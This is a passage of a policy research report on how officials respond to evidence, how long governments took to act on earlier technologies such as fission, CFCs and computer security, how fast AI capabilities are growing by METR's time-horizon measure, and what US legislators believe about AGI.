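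Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, measured uncertainty directly. They recruited 400 people, mostly between 2017 and 2019, at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, at the two banks' headquarters and by video call. Only 21 per cent were policymakers, mainly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were researchers and aid agency staff. Each participant assigned probabilities to the effects that a hypothetical programme of cash payments to families or school meals might have on enrolment. Vivalt and Coville then showed each participant two invented study results, chosen at random to be better or worse than the participant had predicted. The results came with wide margins of error, narrow ones or none.

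Respondents changed their views more after good news than after bad. The odds that they gave the new results more than half the weight were about twice as high after good news. Respondents also paid too little attention to the margins of error, but this result is less certain and was statistically significant in only one of the three versions of the analysis. Vivalt and Coville simulated how both biases would affect a typical respondent who read six studies. The respondent would think the programme about 9 per cent more effective than the evidence warranted, and would give a range of likely effects 31 per cent too narrow.

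The policymakers began with higher expectations than the researchers and were more certain of them, although they said they knew less about the research. All three professions showed similar biases when they saw evidence, so the policymakers' opinions probably differed because of what they had seen before. Someone who starts out confident will change their mind slowly even if they reason perfectly.

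The preference for good news may not be a general trait of officials. Hjort and colleagues found little sign of it among the Brazilians, though their test was not very precise. *Belief updating*, a discussion paper from the German research centre WZB, describes a laboratory experiment that found no such bias when only money was at stake. Good news about AI is also hard to define. A forecast that AI will soon do most office work might please a finance minister thinking of growth but alarm a labour minister thinking of unemployment.

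### Misreading unwelcome evidence

Officials have to read evidence correctly before they can weigh it. In 2014, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues invited all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors to take part in a survey, and 954 did (*The Role of Evidence in Politics*, 2017). Some saw a table with the numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied parents at two fictitious schools. They had to work out for themselves that 84 per cent of parents were satisfied at one school and 75 per cent at the other. Others saw a similar table about companies that maintain roads.

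When the suppliers had neutral names such as "School A" and "School B", about three-quarters of the councillors correctly identified the better one, and their politics made no significant difference. The researchers then labelled one supplier public and the other private, a choice that Danish local politicians have long argued over. Of the councillors whose views the correct answer supported most strongly, 84 to 98 per cent found it, compared with only 38 to 61 per cent of those whose views it most contradicted. The difference was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons.

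Showing councillors more evidence did not reduce the influence of their preferences. In another experiment they saw one, three or five comparisons of rehabilitation centres, all pointing the same way. When the private centre was better, the gap in correct answers between councillors who would welcome that answer and those who would not grew from 28 percentage points with one comparison to 50 with five. Most of the increase came from councillors who liked the answer and became better at finding it, while the others hardly improved. When the public centre was better, the gap grew by a similar amount, but that could have been chance.

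The councillors were asked only which school did better according to the table. Someone with years of experience of private schools could reasonably trust that experience more than one table, but that does not excuse most of the errors. A sample of about a thousand ordinary Danes made similar mistakes, so politicians are not unusual in this respect.

Politicians may be harder to correct than voters. Christensen and Moynihan tried to reduce the bias by telling people that they would have to justify their answers, which worked better on voters than on politicians. Among voters, it worked best on those most interested in politics, which is evidence against the idea that people who go into politics are stubborn from the start. Christensen and Moynihan therefore suspect that the job itself makes politicians resistant, although they did not design the experiment to test this.

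The Danish results are relevant to testing an official's understanding of AI. An official who cannot restate a warning accurately may never have heard it, in which case a briefing would help. But the official may also have read it carefully and got it wrong because the conclusion was unwelcome, and then a longer report might help only the people who already agreed with it.

### When officials accept the evidence

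Evidence sometimes leads to action fairly directly. In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues studied 1,818 Brazilian mayors who were due to attend a national convention in 2016. They invited about half, chosen at random, to a 45-minute talk on research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality sent such letters. Among municipalities whose mayors had not been invited, 32 per cent did. Attending the talk raised the probability of sending them by 10 percentage points.

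Only 38 per cent of the invited mayors came, so the gain across everyone invited was about four percentage points. The policy was also very easy to adopt, because a letter is cheap, brings in money and will lead few voters to campaign against it. The researchers could not entirely rule out that the talk simply reminded mayors about unpaid taxes. If it had, one would expect mayors to become more likely to adopt a different tax policy as well, but they did not.

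American cities did worse, even with evidence they had produced themselves. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 cities ran with a team of behavioural scientists between 2015 and 2019. Most tested the wording of a cheap letter or online message, such as a simpler notice about an unpaid fine. City staff had helped design the trials, lawyers had cleared the wording, and the scientists had explained the results in short, non-technical reports. Yet the cities adopted the new version in only 27 per cent of cases.

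The strength of the results made little difference to what cities adopted. They took up 30 per cent of the versions that had a statistically significant benefit and 25 per cent of those that appeared to do harm. The most important factor was whether the city had already been sending that kind of letter or email. Cities adopted the new wording in 14 of the 21 cases where they had, but kept the message in only 6 of the 52 cases where the trial had introduced it. Researchers and behavioural scientists predicted a gap of 11 percentage points between these two adoption rates, but the actual gap was 55.

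DellaVigna and colleagues blame this pattern on organisational inertia. A city that already sends a letter has someone whose job is to send it, and that person can change the words, but a new letter needs someone to take it on after the trial ends. Ignorance does not explain the pattern, since 14 of 15 city staff who said they remembered a result recalled it correctly years later. Cost explains little of it, because the gap was just as wide for emails, which cost almost nothing to send. When the researchers asked what would help, city staff put priority from their leaders first and rated stronger evidence and reminders among the least useful.

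For AI, this is evidence for the third explanation of inaction, that officials understand the problem but fail to act on it. It also suggests that they can fail to act even without a lobby, a partisan dispute or a divided legislature, since changes in these cities could disappear without anyone opposing them.

### Evidence on AI itself

Very few researchers have studied how officials respond to evidence about AI. Political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information, and others were plain invitations for comparison. The researchers measured whether legislators engaged with the material, for example by following a link. Stories drew about as much engagement as expert information, and both drew more than the plain invitations.

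This is surprising for such a technical subject, and it helps to explain why the simple account of a race with China has done so well in Washington. But the experiment measured attention rather than changes of mind. A click shows only that a legislator, or an assistant who reads the legislator's email, was curious enough to look.

The best measurement of change comes from a survey whose two rounds happened to fall on either side of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports how 524 elected officials answered in the spring of 2022 and how 504 answered the same questions a year later. The officials served counties, towns and townships of more than 1,000 people.

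| Share of local officials who | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Thought government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| – Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| – Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Expected AI's overall effects up to 2100 to be positive | 37% | 22% |
| Expected them to be negative | 35% | 55% |

Republicans moved much further than Democrats. Part of the reason could be that Democrats had less room to move, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because the odds of an official favouring regulation also rose more among Republicans, by a factor of 2.8 compared with about 1.8 among Democrats. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on each party's change is about eight points, so the Republican shift is far larger than chance could produce, and the Democratic shift is only just larger.

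The study's design leaves the cause of the change uncertain. Hatz and colleagues drew two separate samples, so they cannot say which individuals changed their minds, or whether some moved towards regulation while others moved away. They also had no comparison group of officials who had never heard of ChatGPT. GPT-4, image generators, extensive press coverage and public warnings from scientists all came in the same twelve months, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate these influences. Officials may have learned something from ChatGPT about what AI could do, or ChatGPT may have been a focusing event, a sudden, visible event that pushes an issue up the political agenda.

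The questions also relate only indirectly to AGI. An official can favour regulating AI because of privacy or biased hiring software without expecting machines to outperform people at most work. Of the specific policies in the survey, stricter data privacy rules had the most support, at 80 per cent. The survey also did not collect probabilities, so there is no way to compare the size of the shift with what Bayes' rule implies.

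Over half of the officials said they would not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, and 57 per cent thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. About a quarter said they did not know whether AI would make a war between great powers more likely.

### How far these findings carry over to advanced AI

All of the experiments on how officials update their beliefs concern ordinary policies with a track record. A mayor who wants to know whether preschool programmes work can look at four trials, and someone can check the answer, but an official who wants to know whether AGI will arrive by 2030 has no earlier case to examine. Most of the disagreement is then about how strongly a warning counts as evidence, and whether the people giving it would say the same thing if it were false. None of these experiments varied the motives of the source.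 In Brazil, mayors received the information through their own national association and well-known universities, and Hjort and colleagues note that officials might treat other sources differently. Officials would probably give a warning from an AI company less than a third of the weight, which would be justified for some companies.

The findings apply better to the parts of the evidence that resemble a study, such as test results from a government institute. In an online follow-up with 877 members of the public, Vivalt and Coville found that people responded more sensibly to a study's sample size than to a margin of error that contained the same information. An institute might therefore do better to tell a minister how many times out of a hundred a model completed an attack than to report a margin of error.

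Another difference is rank, since these studies cover mayors, councillors and middle-ranking staff but no president or prime minister. However, senior leaders rarely read research themselves. They rely on briefings from people much like those at the development-bank workshops, so a leader can mistake an adviser's overconfident judgment for settled fact.

Motivated misreading depends on having a position to defend. In 2022 and 2023, Republican and Democratic local officials disagreed about AI policy but held similar views on most of AI's likely effects, so it was a good time to show them evidence. Since then, President Trump has called fear of AI a hoax, which gives officials in his party a position to defend. If the Danish results apply, the same report on AI risk should divide American officials by party more now than it would have in 2023, though nobody appears to have tested this.

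People who are unfamiliar with AI should change their opinions more easily because their prior beliefs are weak, and the 18-point jump in support for regulation within a year fits this. Opinions that form so quickly can also reverse quickly, so a single survey taken soon after a dramatic release is a poor guide to what officials will think two years later. However, the policymakers in the workshop had less knowledge and more certainty, so people who know little are not always open-minded.

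The finding about inertia probably applies to AI with the least adjustment, because inertia depends on how organisations work and hardly at all on the subject. Most proposals for advanced AI, such as inspectors inside laboratories, would require routines that no government yet has, and cities dropped most of their new routines even when the routine was a single letter. Governments could overcome this if the stakes of AI lead leaders to give it priority, which the city staff said they lacked. Otherwise, governments are more likely to act through systems they already run, such as export licences for chips or cyberattack reporting. Chip controls reveal little about what a government believes, both because of rivalry with China and because the office that issues the licences already existed.

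## How long governments took to grasp earlier technologies

American cities often dropped a new letter even after helping to test it. Whole governments show a similar inertia over decades, leaving a policy almost untouched for years and then changing it a lot at once. Political scientists have measured these jumps in budgets and laws, and the history of earlier technologies gives a rough idea of how long governments can take to make one.

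### Why institutions move in jumps

A government is responsible for thousands of subjects, but a cabinet or legislature can debate only a few at a time. It leaves the rest to specialists, usually an agency, a committee and the companies or professions they deal with. In 1993 the American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones called this arrangement a policy monopoly. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that a policy monopoly controls both how people define an issue and who has access to the decisions. Evidence against the policy can then accumulate for years without reaching anyone who has the power and time to act on it. When the monopoly breaks down, politicians who had ignored the subject turn to it together, and policy changes sharply. Baumgartner and Jones called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term they took from evolutionary biology.

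The evidence that officials ignore most signals and overreact to a few comes mostly from budgets. Under an older theory, incrementalism, officials adjust last year's figure slightly. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) pointed out that yearly changes would then form a bell curve. Officials who ignore most signals and overreact to a few would instead produce a tall peak of tiny changes, few moderate ones, and many more very large ones than in a bell curve. Jones and Baumgartner simulated this behaviour and got results that matched American government budgets.

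Denmark's budget shows the pattern in an ordinary year. Between 1985 and 1986 the median change across all government programmes was 1.4 per cent, but energy and environment lost more than 20 per cent of its budget while the foreign affairs and justice ministries gained 13 per cent (Breunig 2006). Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, found the same mixture of tiny and very large changes in many Western democracies. The pattern does not seem to be a statistical artefact. Epp and Baumgartner, in *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgets?*, removed several features of the American federal data that could have produced it, and the distribution of budget changes hardly altered.

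Wars and recessions are also sudden, so a jump in spending doesn't prove that officials had been inattentive. Comparing the stages of policymaking helps to separate the two explanations. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) found more friction at the later stages (including laws and budgets) than at the earlier ones (such as debates and questions) in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. If outside shocks caused all the jumps, the early stages should be about as uneven as the late ones. Holding a hearing takes little effort, whereas a law needs a majority, money and someone to enforce it. Talk about AI should therefore respond to events much sooner than statutes do, even in a government where nobody opposes action.

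Focusing events can break a policy monopoly. In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to his *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), most such events change the dominant issues in their field, but a place on the agenda does not guarantee a new law. Interest groups that want change treat the event as proof of a wider problem, while those that benefit from the existing policy call it an isolated accident. The outcome depends partly on which groups had already organised.

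John Kingdon, who popularized the idea of focusing events, used a loose definition that included powerful symbols and a policymaker's own experiences. Birkland (2018) thinks this is too broad and prefers to limit the term to sudden, unpredictable events. The difference matters for computer security because a film that frightens a president is a focusing event only under Kingdon's definition.

Waiting for such an event is risky because of the Collingridge dilemma. A technology's effects are hard to foresee early on, which Collingridge called a problem of information. By the time the effects are clear, companies have invested in the technology, customers rely on it and other products depend on it, so it is hard to change. He called this a problem of power. He recommended reversible decisions, flexible designs, and introducing a technology slowly enough for people to learn from small mistakes,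 rather than bans on whatever governments could not foresee. This advice is hard to follow when a developer can release a product to hundreds of millions of people in a few weeks.

Larry Downes wrote in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that technology grows exponentially while law and society adjust in small steps. Writers on regulation call this the pacing problem. If Baumgartner and Jones are right, most of the law's adjustment instead comes in occasional large steps. The gap between a technology and its rules would then be widest just before a large step, and a critic who measured it at that point would find the government hopelessly behind.

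### Five earlier technologies

The table below gives the recognition and response lags for five technologies. Governments wanted to exploit fission, so the binding measure for it is the creation of an organisation with the authority and money to build a bomb.

| Technology | First credible warning | Official acknowledgement (recognition lag) | First binding measure (response lag) | What changed officials' minds |
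|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission, United States | August 1939 | October 1939 (2 months) | August 1942 (34 months) | An expert with access, then fear of a rival and an ally's calculations |
| Recombinant DNA, United States | September 1973 | October 1974 (13 months) | June 1976 (20 months) | Experts inside the system, and a cheap remedy |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals, United States | June 1974 | June 1975 (12 months) | March 1978 (33 months) | Scientific advice and a cheap remedy |
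| Computer security, United States | April 1967 | June 1983 (194 months) | September 1984 (15 months) | A film, and a president who asked about it |
| Social media and children, Britain | March 2011 | October 2017 (79 months) | October 2023 (72 months) | Visible harm |

**Nuclear fission.** Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin in December 1938, and within weeks physicists in several countries suspected that the reaction could sustain itself. Enrico Fermi described the possibility to officers at the Navy Department in March 1939, with little effect. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York who feared a German bomb, then helped write a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August, which Albert Einstein signed. Szilard gave it to Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew the president and who saw him on 11 October. A new government committee on uranium met ten days later.

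Recognition came very quickly, but the committee started with only $6,000 for materials. The American physicists had not shown that a bomb would be small enough for an aircraft to carry. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Britain, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of a rare form of uranium. A British committee known as MAUD spent over a year checking the idea. Its July 1941 report raised the estimate to about 11 kilograms, still small enough for a bomb, and said the first could be ready by the end of 1943.

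Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American committee, put the report in his safe. The physicist Mark Oliphant discovered this when he flew over in August to ask why nobody had replied, and he began to lobby American scientists. In October Roosevelt's chief scientific organiser, Vannevar Bush, took the British conclusions to the president, who told him to speed up the work. In August 1942 the army set up the Manhattan District, which gave the Manhattan Project its name. The letter had secured the president's attention, but the government committed itself only after it had a specific estimate of how much uranium a bomb would need and how long it would take to build. By then the German army had concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war and had given up control of its project, so the fear of a German bomb that drove the Americans was partly out of date.

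**Recombinant DNA.** In 1972 biologists in California learned to join DNA from different organisms, and by 1973 they could put the result into bacteria, which copied it. Some biologists worried that someone might accidentally give a common gut bacterium a gene that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. After a conference that summer, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll published a letter of warning in *Science*. In July 1974 a group under Paul Berg of Stanford asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments. The group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee. The NIH did so in October.

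About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to match laboratory precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. The NIH turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976. The NIH funded their field and already took advice from scientists like them, so Berg and his colleagues did not need to reach the president. It could also enforce the guidelines by withdrawing grants. The precautions, such as sealed cabinets and weakened bacteria, burdened researchers far less than giving up the research would have.

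The process was quick partly because it was narrow. The guidelines did not bind companies that used their own money, and bills to extend them failed in Congress in 1977 and 1978. The Asilomar meeting concentrated on accidents and largely left aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. The NIH began relaxing its rules at the end of 1978, as researchers gained experience and the feared accidents did not occur. The original precautions may have been excessive, but because they were guidelines, the agency could loosen them without waiting for Congress. Collingridge would later recommend similar flexibility.

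**Ozone-depleting chemicals.** In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs are almost inert near the ground. Molina and Rowland argued that they drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone, which shields the surface from ultraviolet light. A year later, a federal task force concluded that the concern was legitimate and that the government should restrict CFCs unless new evidence removed the concern. The National Academy of Sciences broadly supported the theory in 1976, and in March 1978 federal agencies issued a ban on nearly all CFC spray cans.

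The government acted on a calculation, before anyone had observed the predicted loss of ozone. That is encouraging for anyone who wants it to act on forecasts about AI. However, spray cans were the easiest use of CFCs to restrict. Manufacturers could switch to cheaper gases or a hand pump, and many customers had already stopped buying the old cans. Refrigeration, foam and industrial cleaning had no such cheap substitute, and plans to restrict those uses lapsed under the Reagan administration in the early 1980s.

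The international treaty took much longer. In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, accepted the need for international limits in 1986, and 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, thirteen years after the 1974 paper. Scientists were still establishing what caused the ozone hole when the countries signed. The hole raised public concern, but the prospect of substitutes also made a treaty affordable.

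**Computer security.** Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, warned in April 1967 that a computer with many remote users could not reliably keep their information separate. The subject reached President Ronald Reagan sixteen years later through *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. Four days later he described the plot to officials and members of Congress and asked whether it could really happen, as The Loop's *An oral history of how the movie ‘Wargames’ inspired Ronald Reagan* (2020) recounts.

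General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, returned a week later and told Reagan that "the problem is much worse than you think". After fifteen months of studies and meetings, Reagan signed directive NSDD-145 on 17 September 1984. Both details appear in a passage from Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* that Barnes & Noble reproduces. Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016) describes the directive as the first from the White House on hacking. All these accounts of Reagan and the film go back to Kaplan, so they are effectively one source.

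Vessey could answer within a week because specialists in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies already understood the danger, but no senior official had wanted to know about it. The film contained no new evidence, and most of the people in the room apparently thought the question absurd. If Reagan had not seen it, the knowledge might have stayed with those specialists for several more years. The directive gave the National Security Agency a large role in protecting civilian systems. Congress objected, and a 1987 law moved much of that work to the agency now called NIST, the parent of CAISI.

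**Social media.** These dates cover only concern about children, and only the British government's response. The American Academy of Pediatrics, a professional body for children's doctors, warned about online bullying and what it called "Facebook depression" in March 2011, when Facebook already had more than 500 million users. In October 2017 the British government published a strategy that treated the safety of social media as a matter for public policy and raised the possibility of legislation.

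A month later Molly Russell, who was 14, took her own life after viewing a large amount of material about suicide and self-harm. Her father spoke publicly about it in January 2019, and in April the government proposed a legal duty of care for online companies. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, under the fourth prime minister to handle the plan. Arguments about free speech, encryption and which legal material companies should have to remove took up most of the six years, so the delay was mostly in responding to a problem that ministers had already acknowledged. Collingridge's problem of power was also much greater than with spray cans, because changing the product threatened how some very large companies made money. Researchers still disagree about how much social media harms the average teenager, and some people who resisted the law had understood the warnings but doubted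 them.

### A quick response to the wrong forecast

Governments can also react quickly to a technology that disappoints. In October 1981 Japan's trade ministry presented plans for a Fifth Generation of computers that would reason from stored knowledge, understand speech and translate languages. The ten-year project began in 1982 and eventually cost about $400 million. Japan had recently overtaken American companies in memory chips and was taking customers from American carmakers, so the announcement was easy to believe.

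Britain started the Alvey Programme in 1983, with £350 million from the state and industry. In October of that year the Pentagon presented its Strategic Computing Initiative, which the AI Now Institute cites as a warning about AGI. Congress relaxed competition law in 1984 so that American companies could do research together, and the European Community began ESPRIT, a large computing programme. The main Western governments all responded within about three years of the announcement, and the Pentagon took only two.

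The Japanese project built working machines with many processors, but it did not produce the promised general reasoning or fluent translation. By 1992 ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap that few customers wanted specialised ones. The Western programmes trained researchers and advanced chip design and parallel computing, but officials had responded to a rival's stated ambitions as though they were achievements. A quick response is therefore poor evidence that a government understands a technology. Washington acted quickly out of fear of a rival both in the 1940s, when a bomb was possible, and in the 1980s, when the forecast was wrong.

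### How far the dates can be trusted

Five cases are too few for an average to mean much. They are also famous because the technology turned out to matter. A list like this leaves out warnings that officials rightly ignored and problems that an agency fixed before they became widely known. A better study would collect all the serious expert warnings from a particular year and track what happened after each one. It would probably find many more false alarms, and perhaps many more quick successes.

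The starting dates are also debatable. Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and offered his patent to the British War Office in 1935, which saw no reason to keep it secret. He had not yet found a reaction that would work, so the refusal was not obviously foolish. Still, counting from that offer would raise the recognition lag for fission from two months to four years.

How long the government took to grasp computer security depends on which officials you count. A Pentagon task force under Ware reported on the problem in 1970, and the Defense Department issued a directive on the security of its own classified computers in 1972. By these dates, which describe the specialists, recognition and response each took a little under three years. The table uses dates for the White House, where recognition took sixteen years and response little more than one. The claim that "the government"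 has not understood AI is similarly unclear unless the speaker specifies whether they mean specialists or the White House.

The response lag for social media depends just as much on the country and harm chosen. Germany set up a task force on online hate speech in September 2015 and passed a law against it in June 2017, a response lag of 21 months compared with Britain's 72. The first binding measure may also fall well short of solving the problem, as the American ban on spray cans did.

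Even so, governments took about three years to get from the warning to the measure for fission and recombinant DNA, and nearly four for CFCs. These are the three cases in which a small group of respected scientists took a specific claim to a government that could act on it alone. Three years is therefore a reasonable assumption for a government that is doing fairly well, though it can take four times as long, as it did with social media.

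### What a lag means at a given pace

The same delay is more serious when the technology is changing faster. If some measure of capability doubles every *D* months, a lag of *L* months contains *L/D* doublings:

*growth during the lag = 2^(L/D)*

During a three-year lag, capability grows about 35-fold if it doubles every seven months and 512-fold if it doubles every four. The table applies the formula to some of the lags above, and to the 83 days OpenAI took to tell Services Australia about the Medicare break-in.

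| Lag | Growth if capability doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 83 days (Medicare notice) | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 33 months (recombinant DNA) | 26 times | 304 times |
| 36 months (fission) | 35 times | 512 times |
| 45 months (CFC spray cans) | 86 times | about 2,400 times |

World production of the main CFCs had been doubling about every seven years before 1974. At that pace, production would grow by a little under half during a lag of 45 months, so the American government had time to wait for its scientific advisers. The formula also gives the longest delay that keeps growth below a chosen limit. A government that wanted to act before AI capability grew tenfold would have about 23 months at the slower pace and 13 at the faster one. None of the five cases would have met either deadline, since even the quickest, recombinant DNA, took 33 months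 from the first warning to a binding measure.

How much harm a lag does also depends on what the rule requires. A rule written for a particular level of capability, such as a ban on releasing any model that passes a named test, may be useless by the time it takes effect. A duty to report incidents or admit inspectors applies whatever the model can do, although the inspectors may need better tools.

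### How fast AI is improving

The doubling times of four and seven months come from a measure devised by METR, which gives AI agents tasks that skilled people have also attempted. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. The horizon measures how hard a task is, in units of human time, not how long an AI can work alone. On tasks they can do, METR's agents are usually several times faster than a person.

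In January 2026 METR (2026) put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. The horizon for Opus 4.5 could plausibly have been anywhere from 170 to 729 minutes, and METR has since corrected an error that affected its measurements. If a one-hour horizon grew 35-fold, it would cover tasks of about a working week. If it grew 512-fold, it would cover tasks of roughly three months of full-time work.

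The answer depends greatly on which years one uses to calculate the doubling time:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth over three years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | about 48 times |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | about 330 times |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | about 5,300 times |

METR rounds 196 days up to seven months, which alone accounts for the difference between 48-fold and 35-fold growth over three years. The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. That revision more than triples the predicted growth over three years, from about 100-fold to about 330-fold, although the models had not changed.

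The formula uses only ratios of horizons, so if METR overestimates every horizon by the same proportion, the error cancels out. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time shifted by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. Because growth is exponential, even a 10 per cent change in the doubling time makes a large difference. Growth over three years is 512 times with a doubling time of 4 months, but 1,024 times with 3.6 months and 290 times with 4.4.

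A horizon 512 times as long also doesn't mean a model is 512 times more capable. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models moved through the easier range in 2024 and early 2025, which may partly explain why horizons have doubled so quickly since 2024.

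The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a program can usually check. Ordinary work depends more on context and on other people, and METR found that success rates drop substantially when people judge the whole result. The measurements are least certain for the longest tasks. Of the 31 tasks that should take a person at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks.

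*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new set of tasks on 20 November 2026, including much longer tasks and some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where success is hard to define. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. However, they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

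Figures from inside the companies suggest that AI can handle only shorter tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success rate on the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam concludes from such data that both the length of task AI can handle and its rate of growth are far below the popular forecasts. He is right about the length, since agents still fail more than half the time even on the two-to-four-hour tasks.

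The rate of progress is less clear. OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March. If the tasks were otherwise similar, the length they could manage at these modest success rates more than doubled in seven months. Naam finds much slower growth in his comparison, which uses an 80 per cent success rate. The 80 per cent figure is more useful to an official who wants to know when companies could leave AI to work unsupervised. For misuse, a lower success rate may be enough, because an attacker can often try again after a failure.

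The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays constant during the lag, but AI may be shortening it by speeding up AI research. METR concluded on 5 November 2026 that progress at Anthropic, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers had spent eleven weeks at the company. Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor over the same lag, so a three-year delay that would have meant 35-fold growth would instead mean more than 1,200-fold growth.

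Outsiders cannot check how well the evidence supports the conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Officials who need to know how quickly the technology is moving have to rely on METR's summary unless their government can obtain the evidence.

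## What US officials and legislators believe about AI

American politicians seldom say when they expect AGI or how likely they think it is. Most of the evidence about their beliefs comes from speeches, hearings and interviews, in which they are also addressing voters, donors and rivals. National security specialists have been more specific, and 111 of them gave dates and probabilities in a confidential survey in 2026.

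### Counting the members who take AGI seriously

One analyst spent a few hundred dollars trying to find out what every sitting member of Congress thinks about AI. The analyst used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, to search the web for each member's public statements. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored how "AGI-pilled" the statements were, how far each member saw AI as a threat to humanity, and how far the member's position rested on competition with China. On the China scale, 0 meant that competition played no part in a member's views on AI, 50 that it was one reason among several, and 100 that it was the only reason.

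The analyst listed 21 members of Congress who seemed to take AGI seriously, ten Republicans and eleven Democrats or independents, so party made little difference. Claude found no substantial statement about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Most of the rest had talked about AI but showed little sign of expecting AGI.

The analyst checked many of the quotations and found few errors, but only spot-checked the scores and warned that they were noisy. Some of the names on the list are doubtful. The analyst cites Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, saying that AI may be one of the most consequential technological changes of the century, and Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, comparing winning in AI to keeping the dollar as the world's reserve currency. Someone who thinks AI is a very important industry but has never considered AGI could have made either remark.

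The count also missed Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, and Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican. At a House hearing in June 2025, Torres said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century, and Johnson said that anyone who felt no urgency about AI was not paying attention. The true number could be higher or lower than 20.

Silence is even weaker evidence. A member on the agriculture committee may have no occasion to discuss AI, and one who privately expects AGI may think that saying so would win no votes. The odds form of Bayes' rule shows how little silence should change an estimate of a member's views. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 per cent of members take AGI seriously, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that a search finds no statement from 15 per cent of these members and 30 per cent of the others. Silence is then half as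 likely from a member who takes AGI seriously as from one who does not, so the odds for a silent member fall to 1 to 18, or about 5 per cent. Silence would have to be very rare among members who take AGI seriously to be much evidence of anyone's views.

Congress's membership is also about to change. Republicans lost both the House and the Senate in November 2026 (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026), and the new Congress meets in January 2027.

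### From a Senate hearing to a House roundtable

Legislators' questions at hearings can reveal more than their speeches, because asking a good question requires some idea of the possible answers. But staff draft many of the questions, and members tend to attend hearings on subjects they already follow.

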